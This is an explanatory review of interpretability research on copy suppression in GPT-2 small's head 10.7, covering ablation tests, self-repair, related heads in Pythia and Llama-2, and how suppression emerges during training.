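Each row now corresponds to a predicted token, whose unembedding vector is the query, and each column corresponds to a token that the head could attend to. For 95.72% of predicted tokens, the highest score in the row was the token's own. For example, if the residual stream contained only a prediction of "love", head 10.7 would attend to "love" more strongly than to any other token in the vocabulary.

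A simpler explanation to rule out first is that the head merely matches similar vectors. Such a head might pass the test because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to convert the residual stream to logits, which makes the vector for predicting "love" much like the vector for reading "love". At "and", it would attend to earlier occurrences of "and", whatever the model was predicting.

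As a control, the researchers repeated the calculation with a query made from the current token's encoding instead of a prediction. A head that only matched similar vectors should do at least as well with this query. In the workshop version of the paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), the matching token's median rank among all the tokens the head could attend to was 1 when the query came from a prediction, but between 64 and 79 when it came from a token's encoding.

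The same test gave quite different results for other heads. Head 3.0, which attends to earlier copies of the current token in the indirect-object task, had a median rank of 2 when the query was a token's encoding and over 1,900 when it was a prediction. For the name movers, the best median rank with any kind of query was 561. The test can therefore distinguish heads that respond to predictions from heads that detect repeats. Head 10.7's rank of 79 out of 50,257 is still far better than chance, so it does tend somewhat to match the current token, but it responds to predictions much more precisely.

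### Removing everything except copy suppression

The weights show what head 10.7 would do in an idealized setting. To find out how much of its real effect is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that deletes everything else the head does. If the model's predictions barely change, copy suppression must account for most of the head's effect.

A head's output is the sum of vectors from the positions it attends to, and the ablation restricts this sum in two ways. The attention restriction keeps the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model currently predicts most strongly, according to the logit lens, and replaces the rest with averages. The output restriction keeps only each vector's component along the attended token's unembedding vector, and discards that component if it would raise the token's logit.

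In "All's fair in love and", the attention restriction keeps the vector from "love" because the model strongly predicts "love" as the next word. The output restriction then keeps only the part of that vector that lowers the prediction of "love". The ablation would remove anything more specific the head was doing, such as recognizing the proverb and promoting "war".

To compare predictions with and without the ablation, the researchers used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the intact model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the altered model gives it $q_i$, the divergence is

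$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. In the invented example with "love", "war" and "hate", removing the entire head gives a divergence of 0.244 nats.

McDougall and colleagues averaged the divergence over OpenWebText for their ablation and for one that replaced the head's whole direct effect with its average. They then defined

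$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head removed}}}$$

A score of 100% would mean that the model predicts exactly as before when the head does only copy suppression, and 0% would mean that its predictions change as much as if the head were removed.

| Restriction | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 95.2% |
| Output only | 81.1% |
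| Both | 76.9% |

The restricted version explained a larger share of the head's effect, 88.1%, in the 1% of positions where removing the head changed the predictions most.

Restricting attention reduces the head's effect very little, so nearly all of that effect comes from attending to tokens that the model already predicts. Most of the shortfall comes from restricting the output. Some of it is probably lost suppression of related forms, because the restriction removes part of the head's suppression of "prison" when it attends to "prisons".

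One description rarely covers this much of a head's behaviour. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined every head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% of them have several unrelated roles. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* also found copy suppression using a different method, sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a layer's output into many simpler features. Some of the features it reports lower the prediction of an earlier token.

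However, McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when head 10.7 suppresses a copy in a given context, or how strongly.

### How much does the 76.9% mean?

KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small error, so halving the error removes about three quarters of the divergence. The 76.9% result is therefore not the share of the head's push that survives the ablation. If an ablation in the invented example kept only half of the push, lowering the logit of "love" by 0.75 instead of 1.5, the formula above would give 76.9% of the effect explained, the same as the actual result. The real figure is an average over many positions with errors of different kinds, so it doesn't mean that half of the push is missing, but a fairly high score can go with sizeable errors.

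The ablation preserved 82% of the head's effect on the loss when measured by net change, but only 45% when measured by absolute change. Errors can cancel in the net figure. If an ablation raises the loss by 0.1 at one position and lowers it by 0.1 at another, the net change is zero. The absolute figure includes both errors in full, so it is a stricter test of whether the explanation is right at each position. By that measure, copy suppression explains less than half of what the head does.

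McDougall and colleagues attribute the low figure mainly to the many positions where the head is of little use. In the 1% of positions with the largest changes in loss, the absolute figure was 73.3%. They also found that the head does harm at almost as many positions as it helps. Harm at many positions is not unusual, since most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect at more than a quarter of positions. Heads 8.10 and 9.5 do harm at most positions, although their average effect is beneficial.

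KL divergence also gives little weight to unlikely tokens. Suppose head 10.7 doubles the probability of the actual next token from 0.01% to 0.02%. This lowers the loss by 0.69 nats but hardly changes the divergence. The ablation tends to delete such effects, because it keeps only what the head does to tokens the model already predicts strongly. The divergence score therefore misses some of what the ablation removes.

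A good measure of copy suppression should also give low scores to heads that do something else. McDougall and colleagues ran the same ablations on every head in the last three layers. Head 10.7 scored highest, at 76.9%, but many of the others scored above 50%, which makes its score less impressive than if the others had been near zero. One likely reason for the high scores is that late heads tend to act on tokens the model is already predicting, so the attention restriction leaves much of their effect intact. The best evidence that head 10.7 is special is its score together with its weights, which few other heads resemble.

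### What the query contains

The attention restriction is also limited because it leaves the head's attention weights unchanged for the tokens it keeps. It can show that head 10.7 attends to predicted tokens, but not that the head attends to them because they are predicted. The query-key table suggests this causal link, but only for queries that contain nothing but a prediction.

McDougall and colleagues tested this directly by recalculating the head's attention score for each earlier token using only the component of the residual stream along that token's unembedding vector. If the head responds simply to how strongly the model predicts a token, this should have made little difference. It preserved only 25% of the head's effect, even though the researchers made no direct change to its output.

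They then made the test more lenient by letting the query include the directions of related word forms and by fitting a scale and an offset for each token in the vocabulary, using data separate from the test text. With these roughly 100,000 fitted numbers, the result rose to 61%, still well below the 95.2% for the attention restriction.

McDougall and colleagues write in their blog post that they had long believed the unembedding direction was the head's main input, because all their experiments had suggested this, but the recalculation changed their minds. Their earlier experiments had shown that the head attends to predicted tokens and that a pure prediction would be enough to find the right one. Both findings still hold, but they don't show that the head relies only on this signal in real text.

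The keys have a similar problem. At the positions where the head was most useful, McDougall and colleagues replaced the key of each strongly attended token with only the part that comes from the token's own encoding. Attention to these tokens fell by a median of 0.09, which is large given that they received only 0.21 on average. With a better approximation, in which the earlier layers processed the token without its context, the median fall was 0.06.

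The failures suggest that these gaps involve copying, rather than a second, unrelated function of head 10.7. In the lenient version of the query test, the altered predictions differed substantially from the originals in 57 of 6,000 cases, and in 39 of those the head had attended most to a capitalized word. Names are natural candidates for copying, so McDougall and colleagues concluded that their test was missing cases of copy suppression. They also found that the rest of the query matters most at the positions where the unembedding direction matters most, as one would expect if both serve the same purpose.

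The indirect-object task gives the clearest evidence that the negative heads attend to a name such as "Mary" because the name movers have already copied it. In this task, the name movers predict the right name before head 10.7 acts. McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' output to the negative heads with their output on sentences about unrelated people. Head 10.7's attention weight on the right name was then only 0.08 higher than its weight on the other name, and for head 11.10 the difference was 0.0006.

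McDougall and colleagues split the name movers' output into the unembedding direction for the right name and the remainder. Adding more of the unembedding direction increased the negative heads' attention to that name, but the remainder contributed slightly more to head 10.7's preference for it. The name movers evidently write other information alongside their prediction, and head 10.7 uses it to find the name. The researchers could not determine what this information represents.

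## What else does copy suppression explain, and does it occur in other models?

If copy suppression explains the negative heads in repeated random sequences and in the indirect-object task, the same heads should be involved in both. McDougall and colleagues tested this prediction and also asked whether copy suppression helps explain why removing a copying head often does so little damage.

### Two odd results with one cause

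Suppose a text consists of four random tokens, $r_1 r_2 r_3 r_4$, followed by $r_1$ again. The induction heads predict $r_2$. Head 10.7 is in a later layer, so it can use this prediction to attend back to the earlier $r_2$ and lower the logit of $r_2$. The induction heads attend to the same position, so head 10.7 looks like an induction head that lowers the logit instead of raising it, although it never has to match the current $r_1$ with the first one. Head 10.7 does much the same in the indirect-object task, but there the prediction comes from the name movers.

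Suppression on repeated random tokens is called anti-induction. If it has the same cause as the suppression of names, heads that do one should also do the other. McDougall and colleagues scored heads on both tasks in GPT-2, Pythia and SoLU models (small research models named after a function inside their MLPs). A head's score is how much it directly lowers the correct token's logit. Among heads with positive scores on both tasks, the two scores correlated strongly, though the paper gives no coefficient.

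This is decent evidence, but including only heads with positive scores on both tasks leaves out those that suppress in just one. The correlation could also come from a general tendency to lower confident predictions rather than from copy suppression. The evidence is much stronger for head 10.7, because its weights and its behaviour in ordinary text both support copy suppression.

A second test compared each head's anti-induction score with how much it suppressed copying in ordinary text, at positions where the model's top prediction had already appeared. No head suppressed copying in one setting and promoted it in the other, but some suppressed it in only one. So the two behaviours often occur together, but not always.

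The result also shows that narrow tests can be misleading. Someone who had studied head 10.7 only on the indirect-object task could easily have concluded that its function involves names.

### Self-repair

Removing the name movers from GPT-2 small does little harm because backup heads take over. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout during training caused this, since it might teach a network to work with missing parts.

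McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of compensation more generally in *The Hydra Effect* and called it self-repair. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added to the logit of the model's original top answer.

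Removing an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more than before. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it could still contribute in models that use it.

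The change in the MLPs doesn't require any spare component. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a token's logit, and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response, for a net effect of 0.3. Removing the early component also removes the later one's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

A copy-suppression head can produce the same effect, but only for tokens already in the text. In the Honus Wagner prompt, the answer, "baseball", doesn't appear, so such a head would have no earlier copy of it to attend to. This is enough to show that copy suppression can't be the general explanation of self-repair.

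### How much of the repair comes from the negative heads?

The indirect-object task is a better place to look, because the right answer is in the prompt. McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and measured the contribution of every later component to the logit difference before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$). A component's share of the repair is its own change divided by the total change:

$$\text{share of } c = \frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_{i}(y_i - x_i)}$$

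The following numbers are invented.

| Component | Before | After | Change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head | −1.5 | −0.7 | +0.8 | 40% |
| Backup head | +0.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | 50% |
| Everything else | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 | 10% |
| Total | −1.1 | +0.9 | +2.0 | 100% |

If the name movers had contributed 2.5 to the logit difference, removing them would lower it by only 0.5. The negative head still pushes against the correct name, but less than before, and this reduction accounts for 40% of the repair.

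In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39% of the repair, and other components accounted for the rest. Nearly all of the two heads' share is probably copy suppression, because their preference for the right name depends almost entirely on the name movers. The 39% figure is for one task in one small model.

Much of the remainder comes from backup heads, which react in the opposite way.

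| | Negative heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| While the name movers copy "Mary" | Attend more to "Mary" | Attend less to "Mary" |
| Effect of attending to "Mary" | Lowers its logit | Raises its logit |
| Without the name movers | Suppress "Mary" less | Copy "Mary" more |

This contrast is clear in the weights. McDougall and colleagues combined the output matrices of the layer-9 name movers with the query-key circuits of later heads, and ranked 141 names by how much attention they would attract after a name mover had copied one of them. For both negative heads, the copied name had a median rank of 1. For the backup heads 10.2, 10.10 and 11.2, it ranked between 136 and 141, so copying a name reduces these heads' attention to that name in particular.

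What the backup heads respond to is less clear. When the researchers removed the right name's unembedding direction from the name movers' output, most backup heads contributed about as much as before. So the name movers must write something else that keeps the backup heads from copying, but nobody has identified it.

"Backup" may also be a misleading name for these heads. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that they sometimes copy names in ordinary text, when nothing has been removed. They also start copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Name movers and backup heads seem to respond to the same cue, and the earlier ones usually act first.

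### Repair in ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues had removed entire layers and tested only factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads and used ordinary training text, a million tokens for most models. They still found self-repair after removing many of the later-layer heads in several model families, so self-repair is not limited to prompts about facts or names.

But repair was much messier than the earlier results suggested. It was usually partial, and for the same head it varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so removing a helpful head raised the right token's logit. Removing one head at a time didn't give cleaner results than removing a whole layer, although the researchers had hoped it would.

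They also found a source of repair that involves no reaction from any head or MLP. Before the unembedding, models rescale the residual stream by dividing it by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. A head that promotes the right token often writes in much the same direction as other components, so removing its output shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller factor, $S'$, which enlarges everything that is left. If $D$ is the head's direct contribution to the right token's logit, and the replacement output contributes nothing, the logit changes by

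$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} - \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

If the right token's logit is 12 above the average logit, the head contributes 0.5, and $S$ is 2% larger than $S'$, then the change is $0.02 \times 12 - 1.02 \times 0.5$, or −0.27. Rescaling has made up almost half of the missing 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this rough because the ratios are so noisy.

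MLPs also did part of the repair, often through a few neurons. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for 10% of the head's effect in more than 40% of the cases where the head mattered most. The important neurons varied with the prompt. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens with the greatest repair.

Self-repair therefore consists of several different effects, including copy suppression. Rescaling made Rushing and Nanda suspect that much of self-repair is a side effect of interfering with the model, though they had first thought that models learned to do it. This would make self-repair less puzzling, since a model never loses a head in normal use and there is no obvious reason for training to produce a way to compensate for the loss.

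They also suggest a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction and many components reduce whatever error remains in it. If an early head fails to correct an error, a later head can still do so. Some heads behave as the hypothesis predicts. For example, head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium contributed less when the researchers added three times its output to its input. But previous-token heads and induction heads did not seem to undergo self-repair, so the hypothesis probably doesn't apply to every component.

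### What ablation measures

The two negative heads also compensate for each other. In "All's fair in love and", head 10.7 lowers the prediction of "love" before head 11.10 acts in the next layer. Without head 10.7, head 11.10 receives a stronger prediction of "love" and suppresses it more.

The average loss rose by 0.0016 when McDougall and colleagues removed head 10.7's effects through every later component, but by only 0.0008 when they left its effect through head 11.10 intact. About half of the indirect effect therefore came from head 11.10, which suppressed too much when it couldn't detect that head 10.7 had already acted. This estimate depends on using the loss, because the KL divergence hardly differed between the two tests, which surprised the researchers.

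An ordinary ablation of head 10.7 therefore measures what the model loses after head 11.10 has partly replaced it. This captures the effect of deleting the head but not what the head does in the intact model, so it can make an important head look dispensable.

Measuring only a head's direct effect has the opposite problem. A name mover may add a lot to the right name's logit, but the negative heads then remove some of it, and the direct effect still counts the full amount.

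It makes sense to report both numbers and investigate any large gap between them. It can also help to remove suspected substitutes together, or to hold later components fixed while removing one head. Rushing and Nanda recommend against replacing a head's output with zeros, which tends to distort the length of the residual stream the most. For one Pythia head, using zeros shortened the stream on all the tokens they examined, compared with about 91% when they used the head's output from unrelated text.

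Ablation is still useful for finding the important parts of a circuit. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so underestimating their effects by a third would seldom change which ones a researcher picks. Underestimation is more likely to mislead for borderline heads and in tasks where repair is nearly complete. Methods that search only for components promoting the right answer miss negative heads altogether.

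### Pythia and Llama-2

Copy suppression also occurs in models other than GPT-2. McDougall and colleagues found suppressing heads in Pythia models with up to about 6 billion parameters. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues found them in the indirect-object circuits of smaller Pythia models (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024).

The copy suppression heads in Pythia suppress "John", the wrong name, whereas those in GPT-2 small suppress "Mary". Tigges and colleagues explain that in Pythia both names are already strong candidates when these heads act, and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often. In GPT-2 small, the name mover heads have already made "Mary" the stronger candidate by that point.

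The main suppressing heads that *Copying Before Suppression* identifies fit this description. Their average attention to the second "John" was 0.934 in the 160-million-parameter model, 0.336 in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.527 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Copy suppression would produce high attention and a lower logit, but these measurements don't show that the prediction of "John" causes the attention.

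A head in a version of GPT-2 small trained at Stanford is a more doubtful case. It lowered the correct name's score less after McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers, as a copy-suppression head should. But it attended equally to both names in the intact model, unlike heads 10.7 and 11.10.

The evidence is weaker in Llama-2, an open model family from Meta. The same researchers examined the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, at positions in ordinary text where the model's top prediction had already appeared. Both models had suppressing heads. The clearest were head 26.28 in the smaller model and head 30.24 in the larger. These heads had much smaller direct effects than the suppressing heads of GPT-2 and Pythia, and some of them did not suppress repeated random sequences.

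McDougall and colleagues think that models with more heads divide copy suppression among them. This is plausible, since Llama-2 7B has 1,024 heads and GPT-2 small has 144. The overall effect could be strong even if each head's effect is weak, but testing this would require adding up the contributions of many heads.

On the indirect-object task, the direct effects in Llama-2 were even smaller, and the heads did not divide into positive and negative ones. The larger models may solve the task without attending directly from the end of the sentence to the correct name. If so, they have no distinct name movers to remove, and the 39% figure has no obvious counterpart in them.

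### Newer models

Replications in models newer than Llama-2 seem scarce. Much of the evidence also comes from one circle of researchers, since McGrath, Rushing and Nanda all worked with McDougall on copy suppression. Several recent papers describe something related, but they don't repeat the tests that supported copy suppression in head 10.7.

In the study closest in subject, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models negated questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of the cases where they had answered the ordinary question correctly.

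The researchers examined Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to see what happens when a model does avoid "Madrid". Head 31.13 normally attends to words that identify the answer, such as "Spain", and promotes that answer. Adding the negation cut the head's attention to these words from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model avoided the answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when the model wrongly repeated it.

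This does not meet the three-step definition of copy suppression. "Madrid" is not in the question, so the model has not copied it from there. The head also attends less to the relevant word, whereas a copy-suppression head attends more. The logit of "Madrid" falls because the head promotes it less, not because the head writes a vector against it. This is more like the mechanism in the indirect-object circuit that reduces the name movers' attention to "John".

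Head 31.13 is also only a small part of the explanation. Restoring its usual contribution from the answer-identifying words raised the log probability of the original answer by 0.129 nats, a relative increase of about 14% in its probability. Restoring the full outputs of five selected heads moved the model's preference 21.4% of the way back towards the original answer, compared with 2.1% for random heads.

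*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) reports a much broader kind of cancellation. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tended to partly cancel the output of the layer just before it. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2. If the two output vectors were equally long, a layer would undo about a fifth of what the previous one wrote.

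Changing the strength of one layer's output changed the strength of the next layer's correction, so the second layer does respond to the first. This should also produce some self-repair, because removing a layer removes the reason for the correction. Unlike copy suppression, though, this correction happens on nearly every token, involves MLPs as well as attention, and doesn't require the model to be predicting a word from the text. Its absence in GPT-2, the family with the best-documented copy-suppression head, is good evidence that the two effects are separate.

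Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split GPT-2 small's weight matrices into simpler parts and traced connections between them. They found that head 8.6, one of the heads that reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name, feeds into the queries of both the name movers and the negative heads. Head 8.6 may therefore directly give the negative heads some information about which name to attend to, in addition to what they get from the name movers' predictions.

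## When and why does a model learn to suppress copies?

McDougall and colleagues explain what head 10.7 does in the trained GPT-2 small, but they don't know why training produced it. They offer three theories, which they call speculative, and propose a test for each. They also warn that the reason a head forms may differ from its main use in the trained model. For example, head 10.7 suppresses "prison" when it attends to "prisons", but it may have learned to do this long after it formed.

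### Three theories

Negative heads may form to curb overconfidence. Suppose a token has probability $p$ and a copying head raises its logit by $\delta$. If the token is wrong, the loss rises by

$$\ln(1 - p + p\,e^{\delta})$$

If the token is right, the loss falls by $\delta$ minus this amount. The table shows the effect of raising the logit by 1.

| Probability before | Fall in loss if right | Rise in loss if wrong |
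|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.380 | 0.620 |
| 90% | 0.065 | 0.935 |
| 99% | 0.006 | 0.994 |

When the model already gives a token 99% probability, the extra push lowers the average loss only if the token is right more than about 99.4% of the time. A head that counters the push would help whenever the token is right less often than that. To test this theory, McDougall and colleagues suggest looking at checkpoints from when a negative head is forming and finding the texts where the head lowers the loss most. If the theory is right, the model should have been almost certain of a wrong token in those texts.

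Negative heads may instead form to curb naive copying. Most words are more likely to appear in a text once they have already appeared in it, so early heads may learn to copy them whether or not they fit. Later heads could then form to correct errors such as "All's fair in love and love". The proposed test is whether negative heads form at about the time other heads start copying.

The last theory is that negative heads form to cancel GPT-2's built-in tendency to predict that each token will immediately repeat. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode tokens and compute logits, so the vector that encodes "the" also tends to predict "the", and the residual stream carries this vector to the end of the network. If this theory is right, negative heads should mostly attend from each token to itself early in training.

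Shared matrices can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in Pythia, which has separate ones. But sharing may still contribute, since suppression was weaker in Pythia and the strongest negative heads they found were in GPT-2 small and Stanford's retrained versions of it, which all share the matrix.

The function words that head 10.7 doesn't suppress are unlikely to cause overconfidence, naive copying or immediate repeats. The fact that the head spares them is therefore consistent with all three theories and doesn't help us choose between them.

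### Entropy and calibration

The main evidence for the overconfidence theory comes from two measurements on the finished GPT-2 small. The first is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

McDougall and colleagues computed each head's effect on the entropy of the model's prediction by comparing the final logits with and without that head's direct contribution. Most heads lower the entropy, as one would expect if they help the model narrow down the next token. Head 10.7 raises it and stands out the most, though heads 11.10 and 8.10 also have noticeable effects.

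The second measurement is calibration. A model is well calibrated if the tokens it assigns 80% probability are correct 80% of the time. The researchers scored overconfidence on a scale where 0 means perfect calibration and 1 means the model is always completely certain. Most heads increase this score, but head 10.7 again stands out by reducing it.

The paper also states that removing head 10.7 turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. This direction is probably reversed. According to the rest of the result, the head reduces overconfidence, so removing it should make the model more overconfident.

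Neither measurement shows why the head formed. Lowering a leading candidate's logit usually spreads out the probabilities, whatever the reason. In the earlier invented example, suppressing "love" raises the entropy from 0.88 to 0.91 nats, even though the purpose is to correct a copying error. A head that formed only to correct such errors would probably look like a calibration head too.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* complicates the theory further with a one-layer, two-head model that learns to sort lists of ten numbers. At first both heads copy numbers, but with some training data one of them later switches to suppression. Removing this head did not change the accuracy, but it slightly raised the loss and the entropy, so the head had made the model more confident. The paper suggests that suppression adjusts confidence in whichever direction lowers the loss. This may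 be right, but the parallel with head 10.7 is loose because the suppressing head has no access to the other head's output.

The training data determined whether this model learned suppression. When the gaps between neighbouring numbers varied little, one head almost shut down. With more variation, that head became a suppressor, and with even more, the two heads divided the range of numbers between them.

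### A period of wrong answers

Studying finished models can't settle which theory is right, since all three are about training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Tejas Dahiya and Cole Blondin come closest to running the test proposed for the naive-copying theory. They used the indirect-object task to follow three Pythia models (160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters) through training.

Accuracy at each checkpoint was measured as how often the right name ("Mary") had a higher logit than the repeated name ("John"), so guessing would give 0.5. All three models started near this level, then fell well below it, and later became almost perfect. The lowest accuracy was 0.317 in the 160M model, 0.293 in the 410M model and 0.363 in the 1B model. This low came at step 2,000 (about 4.2 billion tokens) in the two smaller models and at step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens) in the largest, around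 the time when copying develops.

The models were not getting worse in general. On a fixed sample of ordinary text, the average loss of the 160M model fell from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 3.14 at the floor and 2.68 at step 10,000, so this average alone would not have revealed the problem.

At the floor, the 160M model rarely predicted even the wrong name. It gave "John" an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, and its top prediction was neither name on 98.67% of the prompts.

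The dip appeared in all nine additional 160M runs, which differed in their random seed, starting weights or order of training data, and the average accuracy at the floor was 0.277. It also appeared with new names and new sentence patterns. On 34 hand-written sentences with more varied grammar, the 160M model chose the right name only once (2.9%).

### What happens at the second "John"

To find which part of the sentence causes the problem, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John", over a few early layers, with the one from a sentence with a different name there. In the 160M model at the floor, this raised the logit difference between the right and the wrong name by 0.953. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered it by 4.123. Random vectors of the same length had almost the same effects (+0.920 and −4.126), so the effects come from destroying the original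 information at that position, not from adding another name.

The state at the second "John" is therefore harmful early in training and essential later. Replacing the state at the first "John", at "Mary" or at a nearby word had effects in the same direction both early and late.

*Detection Without Suppression*, which reports the same dip in 15 training runs, gives some evidence that the early model has the information that "John" occurs twice. From the 160M model's internal state at the second name, a simple classifier could identify whether the name was a repeat with 99% accuracy. The classifier already reached about 89% on a model with random weights, so this is less impressive than it sounds, but the information was available while the model was giving wrong answers.

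A simple signal for repetition doesn't seem to cause the errors either. When Dahiya and Blondin subtracted the direction that best distinguished repeated names from new ones, accuracy at the floor fell further, from 0.317 to as low as 0.230.

### Finding the heads that copy

To test whether copying was to blame, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of one head at a time at the floor. They kept a head if replacing it made "Mary" more probable and improved its lead over both "John" and a name that was not in the sentence. This left 21 of 144 heads in the 160M model, 17 of 384 in the 410M model, and 22 of 128 in the 1B model. They then tested these fixed lists on different prompts, because heads chosen for their effect on certain sentences will tend to look important on those sentences.

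Replacing a head's output with its output from another sentence may introduce another name, which could compete with "John" and improve the result for the wrong reason. Dahiya and Blondin therefore used each head's average output over many sentences in which no name occurs twice. These sentences shared no names or sentence patterns with the final test sentences.

Replacing the selected heads' outputs with these averages improved the logit difference at the floor by 0.804 in the 160M model, 0.285 in the 410M model and 0.381 in the 1B model. On the main set of prompts, the wrong name's average lead was 0.753, 0.702 and 0.543. The selected heads seem to account for all of the preference for the wrong name in the 160M model, about 40% of it in the 410M model and about 70% in the 1B model. This comparison is rough because the two measurements used different prompts.

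The researchers also built 200 control sets from heads in the same layers with similar attention and output. In the 160M model, the selected heads improved the logit difference by 1.092, while no control set improved it by more than 0.056 on the same sentences. The result was much less clear in a second 160M model that they trained themselves, where the selected heads improved the logit difference by 0.319 and the best control set improved it by 0.316.

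The results so far show that the heads do harm, but not that they copy. To test whether they copy, Dahiya and Blondin kept the sentence the same but replaced the information that the selected heads read at the first "John" with information from a sentence that had another name there, such as "Tom". In the 160M model, the logit of the original name fell by 2.03 and the logit of the substituted name rose by 2.26. The effects were smaller in the other two models but had the same directions. This is good evidence of copying, because the heads promoted whichever name they read.

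The model also doesn't seem to give a name a special bonus for occurring twice. In the 160M model, two mentions raised a name's logit by 1.05 less than the sum of their separate effects. Ordinary copying is probably enough to explain the wrong preference, since the model has two chances to copy "John" and only one to copy "Mary".

### Following the suppressing head backwards

To study suppression, Dahiya and Blondin started from the fully trained models. They replaced each head's output with its average and picked the head whose replacement most reduced the model's preference for the correct name. They found head 8.9 in the 160M model, 12.12 in the 410M model and 11.0 in the 1B model. All three heads attend to the second "John", and their output lowers its logit.

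Replacing head 8.9 cut the final logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13, though accuracy remained at 0.78. Much of the model's preference for the right name depends on this head, but other components also contribute to it.

The researchers then measured the same head at earlier checkpoints. The last column below is the head's output along the unembedding vector of "John", and negative values lower the logit for "John".

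| Step | Tokens seen | Attention to the second "John" | Output towards "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.1 billion | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (floor) | 4.2 billion | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (end) | 300 billion | 0.934 | −6.220 |

At the floor, the head pays almost no attention to the repeated name. A thousand steps later, attention is at 91% of its final value, but the output is at only 22%. The head evidently learns where to attend before its output becomes strong. The 410M model shows the same order. Its head's attention rose from 0.062 at the floor to 0.722 at step 3,000, while its output reached only −0.246, compared with −2.105 at the end. Attention later fell to 0.336. The 1B model has measurements at only two points, and its attention rose from 0.014 at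 the floor to 0.527 at the end.

Tracing a single head backwards could miss a different head that suppressed "John" earlier. Tigges and colleagues found that heads in the 160M model often lose a role during training while others take it over. One head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. However, the model did so badly at its lowest point that it is unlikely any head was suppressing "John" effectively then.

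### Transplanting the head

Something else could have fixed the errors at the same time as the head became active. To check this, Dahiya and Blondin copied the finished head's weights into the same head of the model at the floor and left everything else unchanged. The early model then ran normally.

In the 160M model, the transplant raised the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.849, so on average the model now preferred the right name. The finished model reaches +3.790. The share of the gap that the transplant closed is

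$$\frac{0.849 - (-0.753)}{3.790 - (-0.753)} = \frac{1.602}{4.543} = 35.3\%$$

| Model | At the floor | With the transplant | Finished model | Gap closed | Accuracy with the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35.3% | 0.687 |
| 410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 67.9% | 0.893 |
| 1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 40.5% | 0.810 |

Transplanting one head, out of 144, 384 or 128 depending on the model, is therefore enough to reverse the wrong preference. As a control, the researchers transplanted eight random heads together, which closed −4.7%, 10.7% and 5.9% of the gap. In the 410M model, transplanting the suppressor along with the eight heads that most strongly promote the right name closed 88.1% of the gap, so most of the improvement in that model comes from nine heads.

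The head had to learn to attend to a different position and to write something different. Strengthening its early version was not enough, since multiplying that version's output by 16 only raised the 160M model's logit difference from −0.753 to −0.535.

The transplanted head takes its input from the early model's residual stream, so that stream must already contain the information needed to find the repeated name, even though the early model's own head has not yet learned to use it.

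### Other models and tasks

The dip also occurs in larger Pythia models, with minimums of 0.297 at 2.8 billion parameters, 0.323 at 6.9 billion and 0.420 at 12 billion. Dahiya and Blondin did not trace individual heads in these models.

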